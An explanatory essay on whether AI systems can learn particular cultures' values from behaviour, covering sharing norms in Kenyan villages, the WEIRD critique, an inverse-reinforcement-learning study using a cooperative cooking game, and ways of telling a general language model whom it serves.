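# Can AI learn the values of particular cultures from human behaviour, and what does one general model miss?

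## What it means for an AI to learn a culture's values

Human communities differ in what they value, what they expect of one another and how much they share. AI systems vary far less, since most chatbots and assistants run on one of a few general models, which developers train on text and ratings from many populations. Researchers in machine learning, economics and psychology disagree about whether such a model can serve communities with different values, or whether an AI would do better to learn each community's values from its members' behaviour.

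Suppose a shopkeeper comes into some money and asks an AI assistant what to do with it. She had planned to invest it in her shop, but a friend in need has asked for it. In one town, her neighbours would think badly of her if she didn't give most of it away. In another, they would expect her to invest it and would consider even a small gift generous. If the assistant recommends giving away half in both towns, it gives poor advice in each.

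In *One size does not fit all*, Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2021) told 228 people from six villages in western Kenya about a person who had 900 shillings of extra income and wanted to save it for a business. This was about two weeks' income for a rural Kenyan at the time. Participants rated how socially appropriate it would be to keep various amounts rather than share them. About a quarter perceived a strict norm against keeping anything. The most common view was that sharing everything was best but keeping a moderate part was acceptable, and about another quarter thought it most appropriate to keep most of the money. There was no village-wide agreement. People with similar characteristics, or in the same networks within a village, tended to perceive the norm similarly, so it is not obvious which community an AI assistant in such a village would be serving.

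### Culture, value and norm

A culture is the set of values, norms and practices that a social group shares and passes on, and that change over time. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Culturally-attuned AI* for learning values by observation. They define culture in nearly the same way and stress that people reshape their culture while they absorb it. A culture in this sense need not be a country, and the two groups they compared both lived in the United States. People also often affiliate with several cultures, as Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*.

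A value is what a person or group treats as worth pursuing, even when it means giving something up. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values is widely used in cross-cultural research, adds that values apply beyond any particular action and that people rank them. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) argues that the trade-off among competing values guides what someone does. Two shopkeepers may both care about security and about their friends, yet part with different amounts of money because they rank the two differently.

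Norms are narrower than values. A norm is a shared expectation about which behaviour is acceptable in a given situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think one ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is a common habit but not a norm in this sense, since people would do it whatever they believed others did or thought. Expectations can also change while values stay the same. When Fromell and colleagues changed their story so that the person could keep the income secret, the share of participants who thought it most appropriate to keep most of the money rose from a quarter to half. The new version changed only what the neighbours could find out, not how much the person might care about the friend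 or the business.

### Conduct, statements and what people care about

An AI that "learns a culture's values" could be learning what people do (observed values), what they say is right (stated values), or what they care about (underlying values). These often differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a 1934 report by the sociologist Richard LaPiere, who found widespread anti-Chinese attitudes in the United States but had himself witnessed tolerant behaviour. It also describes a survey in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Researchers call this kind of mistake about other people's views pluralistic ignorance. Because of it, a norm can survive in a group whose members privately reject it.

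Sharing under social pressure is the harder case for an AI that learns by watching people. *Does Africa Need a Rotten Kin Theorem?* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2015) reports an experiment in 26 farming communities in western Kenya. Each participant received either 80 or 180 shillings and divided the money between safe, private savings and a risky investment, which had an even chance of returning five times the stake or nothing. Some participants had to announce their investment and its result to everyone present. Women with the larger sum could hide it by investing no more than 80 shillings, and they were more likely to do so when they had to make an announcement, although this lowered their expected earnings. The effect was largest among women whose relatives were in the room, and men showed no similar tendency. Another group could pay a fee to avoid the announcement. Of those who could afford it,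 30 percent paid, giving up an average of 15 percent of their earnings.

A system that saw only the gifts passing between households in these villages would record generosity and miss the people who pay to avoid giving. This avoidance is behaviour too, so a system that saw both might draw a better conclusion. Fromell and colleagues recommend asking people about norms directly instead of inferring them from conduct.

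How much this matters depends on what the AI is used for. If it only has to forecast how much a village will share, a record of past sharing can be enough. The shopkeeper's assistant needs to know both what her neighbours will think and what she wants, because she may be looking for a way around the norm.

### How a general model gets its values

A foundation model, or general model, is a large model that developers train once on broad data and then use for many tasks. Language models acquire their general abilities in pretraining, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as the stage in which developers feed a model large bodies of text. The model learns to predict how the text continues. The text contains the values its writers expressed, but text from the web leaves out most people with limited or no internet access, whom Mihalcea and colleagues put at 37 percent of the world's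 population.

Developers then adapt the model to answer questions. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next comes preference tuning, which trains the model further on people's ratings of its answers. In the common form that *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes, people choose which of two answers to a question they prefer, and training rewards the model for producing the kind of answer they chose. The raters are seldom representative of the world's population. A comparison of training methods in *Large Language Models* (2026) lists a narrow population of raters and almost entirely English data among the limitations of the work that made this procedure standard. Mihalcea and colleagues cite a survey of Mechanical Turk, a platform where researchers hire people to label data, in which 75 percent of the workers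 were in the United States and 16 percent in India.

Ratings from a mixed population can produce one group's answer. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer the advice to share the windfall, 40 prefer the advice to invest it, and nobody records which town each rater comes from. If a developer fits a single score to each answer, sharing will score higher, and tuning for the highest score will push the model towards that advice for users in both towns. If the model has to name an amount, and training penalises its distance from the raters' own figures, the best single figure lies somewhere between those of the two towns. Pooling means fitting one model to data from many groups without recording who belongs to which. Because text often contains clues about where its author lives, a general model may still hold a good deal of information about how the towns differ, yet give the majority's answer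 when nobody mentions a town.

The ratings may also matter less than this account suggests. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four small open models through training, using 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers largely set the stances, often early on, and the choice of examples made a large difference. One model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 after training on real conversations with an earlier chatbot. The same model barely moved towards neutrality when trained on synthetic task examples, and gave more answers in favour of immigration. Preference tuning on a standard dataset then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two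 answers did differ in values, preference tuning could shift the model's stances. They did not study pretraining, and their largest model had only eight billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to leading systems. Still, it puts some of the responsibility on whoever selects the example answers, and a more diverse panel of raters would not by itself change those answers.

### Inferring values from behaviour

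A reward function assigns each situation a number for how good it is for the agent, and the agent chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In the shopkeeper's case, the function might give 3 points for a better shop, 2 for a friend whose need is met, and minus 4 for the neighbours' disapproval. If the neighbours would disapprove of her keeping the money, investing scores minus 1 and giving scores 2, so she gives. If they would not, investing scores 3, so she invests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats a reward as a modelling device and distinguishes it from human values. The example shows why this distinction is needed, because one number has to represent affection, ambition and fear of gossip together.

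Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the rewards and learns how to act. Oliveira and colleagues applied IRL to people playing an online cooking game. They chose it because an agent with an inferred reward function can act in situations that its human examples never faced, which an agent that only copies their moves cannot do. The inferred reward function depends on which features of a situation the designers let the system take into account. For example, the shopkeepers in the two towns could have identical values and behave differently. If the designers left out the neighbours' disapproval, the system would most likely attribute the extra giving in the first town to a greater concern for friends.

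### Four games that measure sharing

To compare sharing across societies, researchers need people everywhere to face the same choice. Economists use a small set of games, played for real money, to measure social preferences, which *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* (2004) defines as how people rank different divisions of a payoff between themselves and others. Bartoš and Levely (2023) review the games' rules and how the results are usually interpreted in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*.

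In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much, if any, to give to another player, who has no say. The first player has no strategic reason to give, so researchers interpret giving as altruism, although people can also give because they dislike inequality or are following a norm.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer costs the player money, so it is a sign that they dislike unfair shares, but a generous offer may come from a sense of fairness or from fear of rejection.

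In the public goods game, players choose how much money to put into a shared pool. The experimenter then increases the pool and divides it equally among all players. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each player earns the most by contributing nothing, so contributions measure how willing players are to cooperate.

In the trust game, one player sends any part of a sum of money to another. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, typically by three, and the receiver returns as much as they like. Researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust and the amount returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

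These readings assume that players in different places think they are in the same situation. Baumard and Sperber (2010) doubt this in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* They suggest that people may play differently because they interpret the game differently, not because of any deep psychological difference. Bartoš and Levely describe an experiment that lends this some support. Maasai players in Kenya showed less trust in a trust game when the experimenter presented it in terms of *osotua*, a Maasai gift-giving relationship, than when the presentation was neutral. The *osotua* framing reminded players of a different norm without changing the stakes.

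### The WEIRD critique

For decades researchers ran behavioural experiments mostly on Western students and reported the results as findings about people in general. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) is the best-known criticism of this practice. It introduced the label WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, to describe the societies that psychologists study most. The paper cites an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, in which 96 percent of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries with 12 percent of the world's population, and 68 percent came from the United States alone. In the leading journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates on psychology courses. The paper also reviews comparative studies on topics from visual illusions to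 fairness, and finds substantial differences between populations, with WEIRD people frequently at the extremes.

Henrich and colleagues expect people everywhere to share much of their psychology, but they argue that researchers can't tell which parts are shared and which are local by studying only one unusual population.

The same complaint applies to a general model whose text and ratings come disproportionately from such societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of attitudes, and compared its answers with those of people in 65 nations. The further a nation was culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (a correlation of −0.70). Developers have replaced the models from around 2023 several times since, so the result does not show how current models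 perform.

### Four positions

Oliveira and colleagues want an AI to learn its values from the community in which it operates, as a child does. A second position keeps one general model and tells it whom it serves. Mihalcea and colleagues discuss tools for this, including prompts and "pluralistic alignment", which means training a single model to accommodate diverse preferences. A third position builds every system on values that all communities share and sets limits that no community can override. Its supporters can draw on Schwartz, who identifies ten basic values that he considers likely to be universal. A fourth position models individuals instead of cultures, and the disagreements inside the Kenyan villages give a reason to consider it. Much of the dispute is about facts: how much communities differ compared with the people inside them, whether behaviour reveals values, what is lost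 when data from different communities are pooled, and whether a general model answers well for a community when it is told whom it serves. Measurement will not settle all of the dispute, because an AI could perfectly learn a norm that harms the people who live under it, such as one that discriminates against women or minorities, and still do wrong by following it.

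## The case for learning each community's values from what its members do

Oliveira and colleagues argue that an AI should learn values by watching the people around it, and keep learning as their community changes. They think developers should not write one code of values for every AI system or try to learn one from everybody's data, because conduct that people accept in one culture may be unacceptable in another. The team includes the computer scientist Rajesh Rao, its senior author, and the developmental psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, who studies how young children learn from the adults around them.

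The claim has become more cautious. An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), called a universal moral code "difficult or even impossible" to construct and held that an AI should acquire its community's moral, ethical and cultural codes. The version published in December 2025 describes the task as challenging and proposes that an AI could learn a community's values. If a universal code were impossible, developers would have little alternative to local learning, but if it is only hard to write, they might still agree on part of one and leave the rest to local learning.

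A system that learns values from a community's behaviour might also absorb prejudice. Oliveira and colleagues accept this risk and suggest filtering what the system learns and does.

### Learning as a child does

The comparison with a child rests partly on neuroscience. The brain seems to learn a society's norms with the same reward systems it uses to learn from rewards in general. A child who often sees people give things away, or does so herself, may come to value giving in similar situations. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Meltzoff says the values children learn are more "caught" than "taught". An AI that infers a reward function from the people around it would be learning in a similar way.

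This is why the team recorded behaviour instead of asking people for their opinions. Earlier projects relied on explicit judgements. In the Moral Machine experiment, people gave their views on the ethics of self-driving cars, and developers trained an AI system named Delphi on people's judgements of described situations. Learning from behaviour doesn't require anyone to put their values into words. It could also let an AI keep up with a culture as it changes, although the agents in this study learned once, from a fixed set of recordings.

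Children learn values from more than watching other people, however. *The Socialization of Cultural Values and the Development of Latin American Prosociality* (Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff, 2025) reviews 60 papers on how children of Latin American heritage become so ready to help others. (Rodolfo Cortes Barragan is also an author of the AI study.) Observation is one of five channels it describes. Others include affectionate touch, life in a large extended family, and language, such as the proverb *haz bien sin mirar a quién*, which tells children to do good without considering who benefits. Caregivers also deliberately teach *respeto*, or appropriate behaviour towards others, even to toddlers. So the children who serve as the model for this kind of AI also listen, take part and receive correction, whereas the agents in the AI study had only recorded movements to learn from.

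### Toddlers who give away food and toys

The idea for the AI study came from experiments on sharing among 19-month-olds in Seattle. Cortes Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff (2020), in *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation*, tested whether infants would give fruit to a stranger. The stranger sat behind a table with pieces of banana, blueberry, grape and strawberry. For half the infants, he seemed to drop each piece by accident onto a tray on the infant's side, then reached for it without success. For the other half, he tossed each piece onto the tray on purpose and didn't reach for it. He never asked for the fruit in words or gave anything in return.

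Of the 24 infants who saw the stranger reach for the fruit, 14 handed him at least one piece. Only one of the 24 in the comparison group did. The researchers then repeated the test with 48 other infants, whose parents brought them in just before a meal or snack. Nine of the 24 who saw him reach still gave him fruit, and none of the comparison group did. Across both experiments, 10 of the 23 infants who gave him fruit when he reached for it did so on every trial and kept nothing.

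A follow-up, *Human infants can override possessive tendencies to share valued items with others* (Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff, 2021), used the infants' own favourite toys and bottles. Many infants lunged or reached for these items when the stranger held them up, which suggests that giving them away was a sacrifice. Even so, 19 of the 48 infants who saw him reach for them gave him at least one.

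The important result for the AI study is that the infants' giving differed by background. In the two papers' combined data on 192 infants, those of Asian or Hispanic/Latino background gave in about 23 percentage points more of the trials than the others, after the researchers adjusted for siblings and for whether the stranger reached. The researchers grouped these backgrounds because social psychologists describe both as cultures in which people highly value their ties to others.

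The sample provides only weak evidence on this point. Parents described only 12 of the 192 infants as Hispanic or Latino and seven as Asian, with some more among the multiracial infants. Hardly any infant gave anything when the stranger didn't reach, so the estimate depends on the infants in these groups who saw him reach, probably about half of them. The standard error is almost seven percentage points, so the true difference could plausibly be from 10 to 36 percentage points. The researchers also had no data on socioeconomic status in the fruit study and warn that it might explain part of the pattern.

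No one observed the infants learning to share, either. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff speculate that parents' values "leak out" through their behaviour and that infants learn by watching. They say their data cannot support any causal conclusion. They also say some infants may have taken the outstretched arm as a command and obeyed it, in which case the gift would be a sign of a different value.

More recent work connects children's behaviour to what their own caregivers value. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff (2026), in *Caregiver Simpatía Predicts Latino Children's Prosocial Behavior*, recruited 100 Latino caregivers and their children, aged four to seven, in a public park in Los Angeles County. The caregivers rated their agreement with 18 statements about *simpatía*, a Latino value that stresses warmth and the avoidance of conflict. The children played a game that measured how generous they were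 with stickers. Children whose caregivers scored higher on *simpatía* were more generous, even after the researchers controlled for age, gender, the mother's education and economic insecurity.

This is better evidence that values pass from adults to children, because the researchers measured the caregivers' values instead of inferring them from ethnicity. It still doesn't show whether children learn the values by watching or by being told, since a caregiver who values warmth probably also talks about it. The study had no comparison group from another culture, and the researchers found the pattern in differences among Latino families. Cortes Barragan and Meltzoff stress these differences partly to avoid stereotyping.

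### The onion soup experiment

To test whether an AI could learn a group's generosity from its behaviour, Oliveira and colleagues needed a task in which people could help someone at some sacrifice to themselves. They adapted Overcooked, a commercial video game in which players control chefs. In their version, two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen. Each chef puts three onions into a pot, collects the cooked soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The chefs keep separate scores, and a round lasts 60 seconds.

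The kitchen is unfair because the chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The chef on the left can help by putting an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves of the kitchen, but this takes time they could spend making more soup.

The researchers recruited 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latinos in the United States as more collectivist on average, meaning that they give more priority to the group's welfare. Each participant played three rounds with what appeared to be another player but was in fact a bot:

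- In Round 1, the participant had the easier side. The bot called for help, with an exclamation mark on the bridge, whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.
- In Round 2, the participant had the harder side. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a bot that put onions on the bridge for them. The other half had a bot that never shared.
- In Round 3, the participant returned to the easier side and the bot asked for help again.

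In Round 1, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. If the two groups really shared equally, a difference this large would come up less than once in a thousand experiments (F = 11.81). Still, most of the variation was between individuals within each group. The standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, both more than twice the gap between the averages.

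Participants whose bot had shared with them in Round 2 gave significantly more onions in Round 3 than in Round 1 (F = 26.89). Those whose bot had not shared gave about as much as before. Latino participants still tended to share more in the later rounds, but the difference between the two cultural groups was no longer statistically significant.

People's generosity depends on how others have recently treated them as well as on their background, so an AI that learns by watching them has to account for both. The researchers trained their agents only on Round 1. If they had used Round 3, the agents would probably have learned different rewards depending on whether the players they learned from had just met a helpful partner.

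The group difference is harder to interpret because men shared more than women and made up 48 percent of the Latino group but only 22 percent of the White group. The researchers describe the effect of gender as twice as large as that of cultural group. When they controlled for gender, age and political orientation, Latino participants still shared significantly more, so the gender mix can't account for the whole difference. But they trained the agents on all the data from each group without a similar correction, so the "Latino" agent may have partly learned how men play.

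The researchers also paid participants the same way whatever their score, so a player who gave away an onion lost points but no money. On Prolific, which supplied two thirds of the participants, the payment was two dollars for about ten minutes. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that the difference might change if players earned money for each soup. They also didn't ask participants what they thought of the other player, so we can't tell who felt sorry for the bot and who was just responding to a request.

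### From recorded moves to a reward function

The researchers cut the recordings from Round 1 into short traces for training. A trace begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it on the bridge or in their own pot. Of the 2,958 traces, 476 (16 percent) ended at the bridge. The researchers used the traces to train four agents. One learned from all the Latino players' traces and another from all the White players' traces. For comparison, a third learned only from traces that ended at the bridge, and a fourth only from traces that ended at the pot.

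Each moment in a trace becomes a list of 18 numbers. Six give the agent's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four show which way it is facing, and four more show whether it is on the shortest path to the stove with an onion in hand. The last four record whether an onion is on the bridge, whether onions are in the pot, and whether the agent and the other chef are each holding an onion.

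A small neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, turns these 18 numbers into a single number, the reward for being in that situation. Training searches for weights that would make a reward-seeking agent move around the kitchen as the players did.

People don't always take the best route to what they want, so the method has to allow for imperfect play. The researchers used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that the probability of a path rises exponentially with its total reward:

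P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Here R(path) is the sum of the rewards along the path. Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If sharing an onion is worth one point more than cooking it, a player is about 2.7 times as likely to share as to cook, and if it is worth two points more, about 7.4 times as likely. The method gets its name from choosing, among the many patterns of behaviour that would fit the recordings, the one with the most entropy. That pattern spreads probability over the paths as evenly as the data allow and so adds as few assumptions as possible.

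Training repeats four steps:

1. The network uses its current weights to give every situation a reward.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm works out how an agent would behave if it pursued those rewards.
3. The program calculates how often this agent would visit each state of the kitchen, and subtracts the result from how often the players visited it.
4. The program adjusts the weights, raising the reward of states that the players visited more often than the agent and lowering the reward of states that they visited less often.

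Suppose the players put 20 of every 100 onions on the bridge and the agent puts only 5 there. The program raises the reward for situations near the bridge and lowers it for those near the pot. In the next cycle the agent goes to the bridge more often, and the gap shrinks. The program stops adjusting the rewards once the agent reaches each situation about as often as the players did.

This procedure captures a group's average behaviour. It would learn the same rewards whether everyone gave away a fifth of their onions or a fifth of the players gave away all of theirs and the rest gave none. Players who moved more onions also have more influence on the learned rewards, because each onion they picked up produced another trace.

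### How the trained agents behaved

To compare the four agents, the researchers calculated a sharing ratio for each:

sharing ratio = average reward per step on a sharing path / average reward per step on a cooking path

They took the paths from participants' recorded play and rescaled the rewards to a common range. If the average reward per step were 0.4 on a sharing path and 0.5 on a cooking path, the ratio of sharing to cooking would be 0.8. A higher ratio means the agent's reward function favours sharing more strongly.

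The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the agent trained on Latino players, the one trained on White players, and the one trained only on cooking. The cooking-only agent's ratio was still above zero because sharing and cooking have some rewarded features in common, such as holding an onion.

The ratio measures what the reward function favours, not how many onions an agent gives away. The University of Washington says the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions, but the published results for the kitchen game consist of sharing ratios and a few example runs, with no count of onions.

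The researchers also examined the reward that each agent had learned for particular features. Both agents placed a high value on onions in their own pot, as expected in a game about making soup. The agent trained on Latino players valued an onion on the bridge more than the agent trained on White players did. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, it also valued the other chef holding an onion at 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the other agent.

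They then tested the reward functions in six new kitchens, without any further training on human play. Sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it in three kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino players had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios where sharing took fewer steps.

The reward functions could carry over to a new layout because most of the 18 numbers keep their meaning there. For example, an onion on the bridge means the same thing wherever the bridge is. An agent that had only memorised a sequence of steps would walk into a counter when the layout changed.

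The "keep or donate" task was meant to show that an agent could apply what it had learned to a different kind of decision. Two agents must each pay 1 unit in expenses at every step, or occasionally 2. The trained agent starts with 5 units and receives 5, 10 or 15 more every 6 to 10 steps. The other agent starts with 2 and receives 2 more on the same paydays. At every step, the trained agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit. Its income averages about 1.25 units per step and its expenses average 1.2, so it has little to spare. The other agent's income averages about 0.25 units per step, so it soon runs out of money without donations.

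The researchers brought two rewards over from the soup game. "Onions in pot" became "I have the resource", worth 1 to every agent. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.27 to the agent trained on Latino players and 0.08 to the one trained on White players. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. Each agent then practised for 100,000 episodes, learning by trial and error how to collect the most reward.

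The agent trained on Latino players donated more often, and it still did when the researchers doubled the length of an episode or changed the chances of a large expense. Both agents tended to donate more when they had plenty of money and the other agent had run out.

Much of this result was built into the set-up. The two agents faced the same task and differed only in how much they valued the other agent having money, so the one that valued this more had more reason to donate. Recognising that giving away an onion and giving away money are similar acts is harder, and the researchers made that connection by hand. They acknowledge this and suggest future research on learning such connections from data.

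The task also had no human players, so it shows only what an agent does when someone applies its soup-game rewards to money. Nobody knows whether Latino participants would donate more than White participants in the same situation. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and write that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people didn't behave as the agents did. One reason they might not is that people may follow different norms for money than for onions in a game, much as the Maasai players in Kenya changed their behaviour when the experimenter mentioned *osotua*.

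### Why infer rewards instead of copying behaviour?

A simpler way to build an agent for each group would be to train it, by supervised learning, to copy the moves people made in each situation. Oliveira and colleagues agree that this would also produce agents that reflect each group's average behaviour, but they give two reasons to prefer a reward function.

One reason to infer rewards rather than copy behaviour is that rewards can carry over to new situations, as they did in the six new kitchens. This is reasonable to expect, but the researchers didn't test a copying agent in the same kitchens. A copying agent given the same 18 numbers would also have its position relative to the bridge, and might have coped with some of the changes. The experiment therefore shows that rewards can transfer between kitchens, but not how much of the benefit comes from inferring them.

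The other reason is that people can inspect a reward function. The administrators of an AI system could check how much it values another person's welfare, both from time to time and after something has gone wrong. With a neural network of billions of parameters, it is much harder to find out why the system behaved as it did.

This advantage depends heavily on the features. The figures for the two agents are easy to interpret because the researchers chose features with plain meanings, such as whether the other chef is holding an onion. They concede that features an AI learned for itself could be hard to interpret, and an AI that works outside a single game would probably need to learn many of its features. Even in the soup game, a single number for each feature is a simplification, because the reward comes from a neural network in which the effect of one feature can depend on the others. The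 motive behind the value of 0.27 is also unclear. It could be kindness, a dislike of unfairness or a habit of doing what someone asks, and the researchers think the reward functions may have captured fairness as well as altruism.

The researchers also didn't train an agent on all 300 participants together, so they can't say how much either group would lose by sharing one. The average across everyone was about 0.18 onions per soup, which is 0.06 below the Latino average and 0.04 above the White one. An agent trained on everyone would probably have fallen between the two groups' agents. Players might not have noticed the difference, because people within each group varied so much.

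The researchers also criticise the "one-size-fits-all" approach of general models, but they did not have a general model play the game, with or without information about whom it was playing for. Their agents had separate reward functions because the training data had been sorted by participants' self-declared ethnicity. The method does not discover which communities exist or which one a person belongs to. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) reports that the team wants culturally attuned AI to recognise context and stay flexible without categorising individuals or reinforcing stereotypes. An AI that learns from whoever is around it might avoid ethnic labels, but the experiment didn't test one.

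Oliveira and colleagues warn that someone could misuse an AI that is good at adopting a community's manner, having it mimic a person's cultural identity to win their trust. An AI could deceive far more people at once than a human impostor could.

In the University of Washington's announcement, Rao predicts that the method would scale with more data from more varied cultures, and suggests that a company could fine-tune its model to a culture's values before deploying it there. The study gives little indication of how much data that would take. The researchers used almost 3,000 traces from 300 people to learn about one choice, between the bridge and the pot, in which the helpful option was obvious. The main open questions they list include how much data an agent would need in a new community and which new features it would need. An assistant for the shopkeeper would have to learn about savings,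 friendship, family obligations and gossip, and no one records most of what people do about these things.

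## The case for one general model that is told whom it serves

Supporters of a single general model argue that it already has much of the knowledge it needs to advise people in many communities, so someone only has to tell it whom it is advising. Developers train general models on text such as advice columns, novels and internet forums, where many people write about savings, friendship and gossip, including how people in different places treat a friend in need.

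In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, as an American might. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green, which is right for most pumpkins there. The model had the information, but asking in Japanese was not enough to bring it out. If the same is true of norms about sharing, the shopkeeper could get good advice by saying where she lives.

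A general model can also switch between cultures within a conversation. It could help the shopkeeper decide what she owes her friend, then draft a letter to a supplier abroad who expects different manners. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that many people have to use English at work but would rather convey their own values than American ones.

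Telling one general model whom it serves also makes it easier to serve people who belong to several groups. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) allows for steering a model by a combination of attributes, so a user could describe herself as a Kenyan Methodist shopkeeper. Someone with one Latino and one White parent would have to choose between Oliveira and colleagues' two agents.

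Telling a general model whom it serves also costs less than tuning a model on a culture's own data. Tuning can help, but Tao and colleagues note that few can afford it, and their examples of those who can are a national AI centre in Sweden and the government of Japan. A village of a few hundred households could not pay for its own model but could add a sentence to a prompt for almost nothing. Small communities save the most this way, but people have also written the least about them, so a general model may have little to draw on.

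### Four ways to tell a model whom it serves

The simplest way to adapt a general model to a culture is cultural prompting, which means telling the model which country or culture to answer for. The user can do this, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Cultural prompting changes the text the model responds to without changing the model.

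Veselovsky and colleagues tested how much it helps to tell a model where the user lives. They gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local, such as which of two names is more likely "here". Adding "I live in Turkey" to a question in English usually worked better than asking in Turkish without naming the country. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in most languages tested, and it reached 68 points for one model in Bengali. Putting a single local word before the question, such as a dish or a currency, greatly narrowed the gap. A shopkeeper who mentions shillings may therefore already have given the model much of the context it needs.

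Naming the country had drawbacks when the researchers asked five models to write short stories. It made the stories more alike, though only slightly for GPT-4o, and a language model used as a judge rated them more stereotypical.

Writing in the local language is a weaker cue. It may lead the model to draw on different parts of its training data, much as people's survey answers can depend on the language of the interview, a comparison made in *Implicit bias in digital health*. Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries and languages that using the local language does not make a model's answers match national surveys. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that a model's judgements of what is morally permissible vary with the language, but only partly match human cultural patterns.

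Still, the local language seems to help models retrieve local facts. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares about 80 models in 13 locales, using questions that depend on local culture and questions that don't, to separate knowledge of a culture from command of its language. In nearly all settings, models had better access to cultural knowledge in the local language, but their weaker command of that language often hid the benefit. Better training in a language could make it a more useful cue. But a model still couldn't use language to work out which of the shopkeeper's two towns she lives in if people in both speak the same one.

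A third method is to put examples or stated norms in the prompt, such as "people here expect you to give most of a windfall to a friend in need". This can supply information that the training text lacks, so it is the most promising option for a small community. But whoever writes the norm down may get it wrong. The landlords who misjudged what other landlords would accept, for example, would have written a misleading prompt.

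Developers can also automate the search for a good prompt, as in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had one language model propose instructions, sometimes with worked examples, and kept those that brought another model's answers closest to survey results. They then tested the instructions on countries left out of the search. The best set-up did better than the simple prompt "You are a citizen of [country]" on four of the five models and worse on the fifth.

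The fourth method changes the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they name a country, and average the differences in activations. The result is a steering vector, which they add to the activations while the model is answering:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

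Steering requires access to the model's internals. Veselovsky and colleagues tried it on Gemma 2, a small open model from Google. With only the local language as a cue, the model chose the local name 61 percent of the time. Steering raised this to about 74 percent, and naming the country raised it to 91 percent. Steering was less accurate than naming the country, but it avoided much of the sameness. The steered model's stories were nearly as varied as those written with no country named, and the judge found them less stereotypical than those written when the model was told the country.

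### Three kinds of pluralism

Telling a model whom it serves does not determine what it should do when those people disagree. Sorensen and colleagues define three kinds of pluralism, and a model would give the shopkeeper a different kind of answer under each.

An Overton pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. It would give the shopkeeper the case for handing over most of the money, for giving part of it and for investing it all. It may not need to know where she lives. Deciding which answers are reasonable is difficult, and a model that includes too many may make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. An earlier system produced the range by combining a general model with models trained for particular communities, but *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to produce the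 range on its own.

A steerably pluralistic model adopts a perspective on request. If the shopkeeper asks what her neighbours would advise, it answers as they would. Cultural prompting aims at this. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, because it steers a model towards one user's values. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can reduce people to stereotypes. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a model should refuse to adopt.

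A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does. In the Kenyan villages where about a quarter of people perceived a strict norm against keeping anything, it would state that norm about a quarter of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but a shopkeeper who wants advice would get an answer picked at random. The model would also repeat harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

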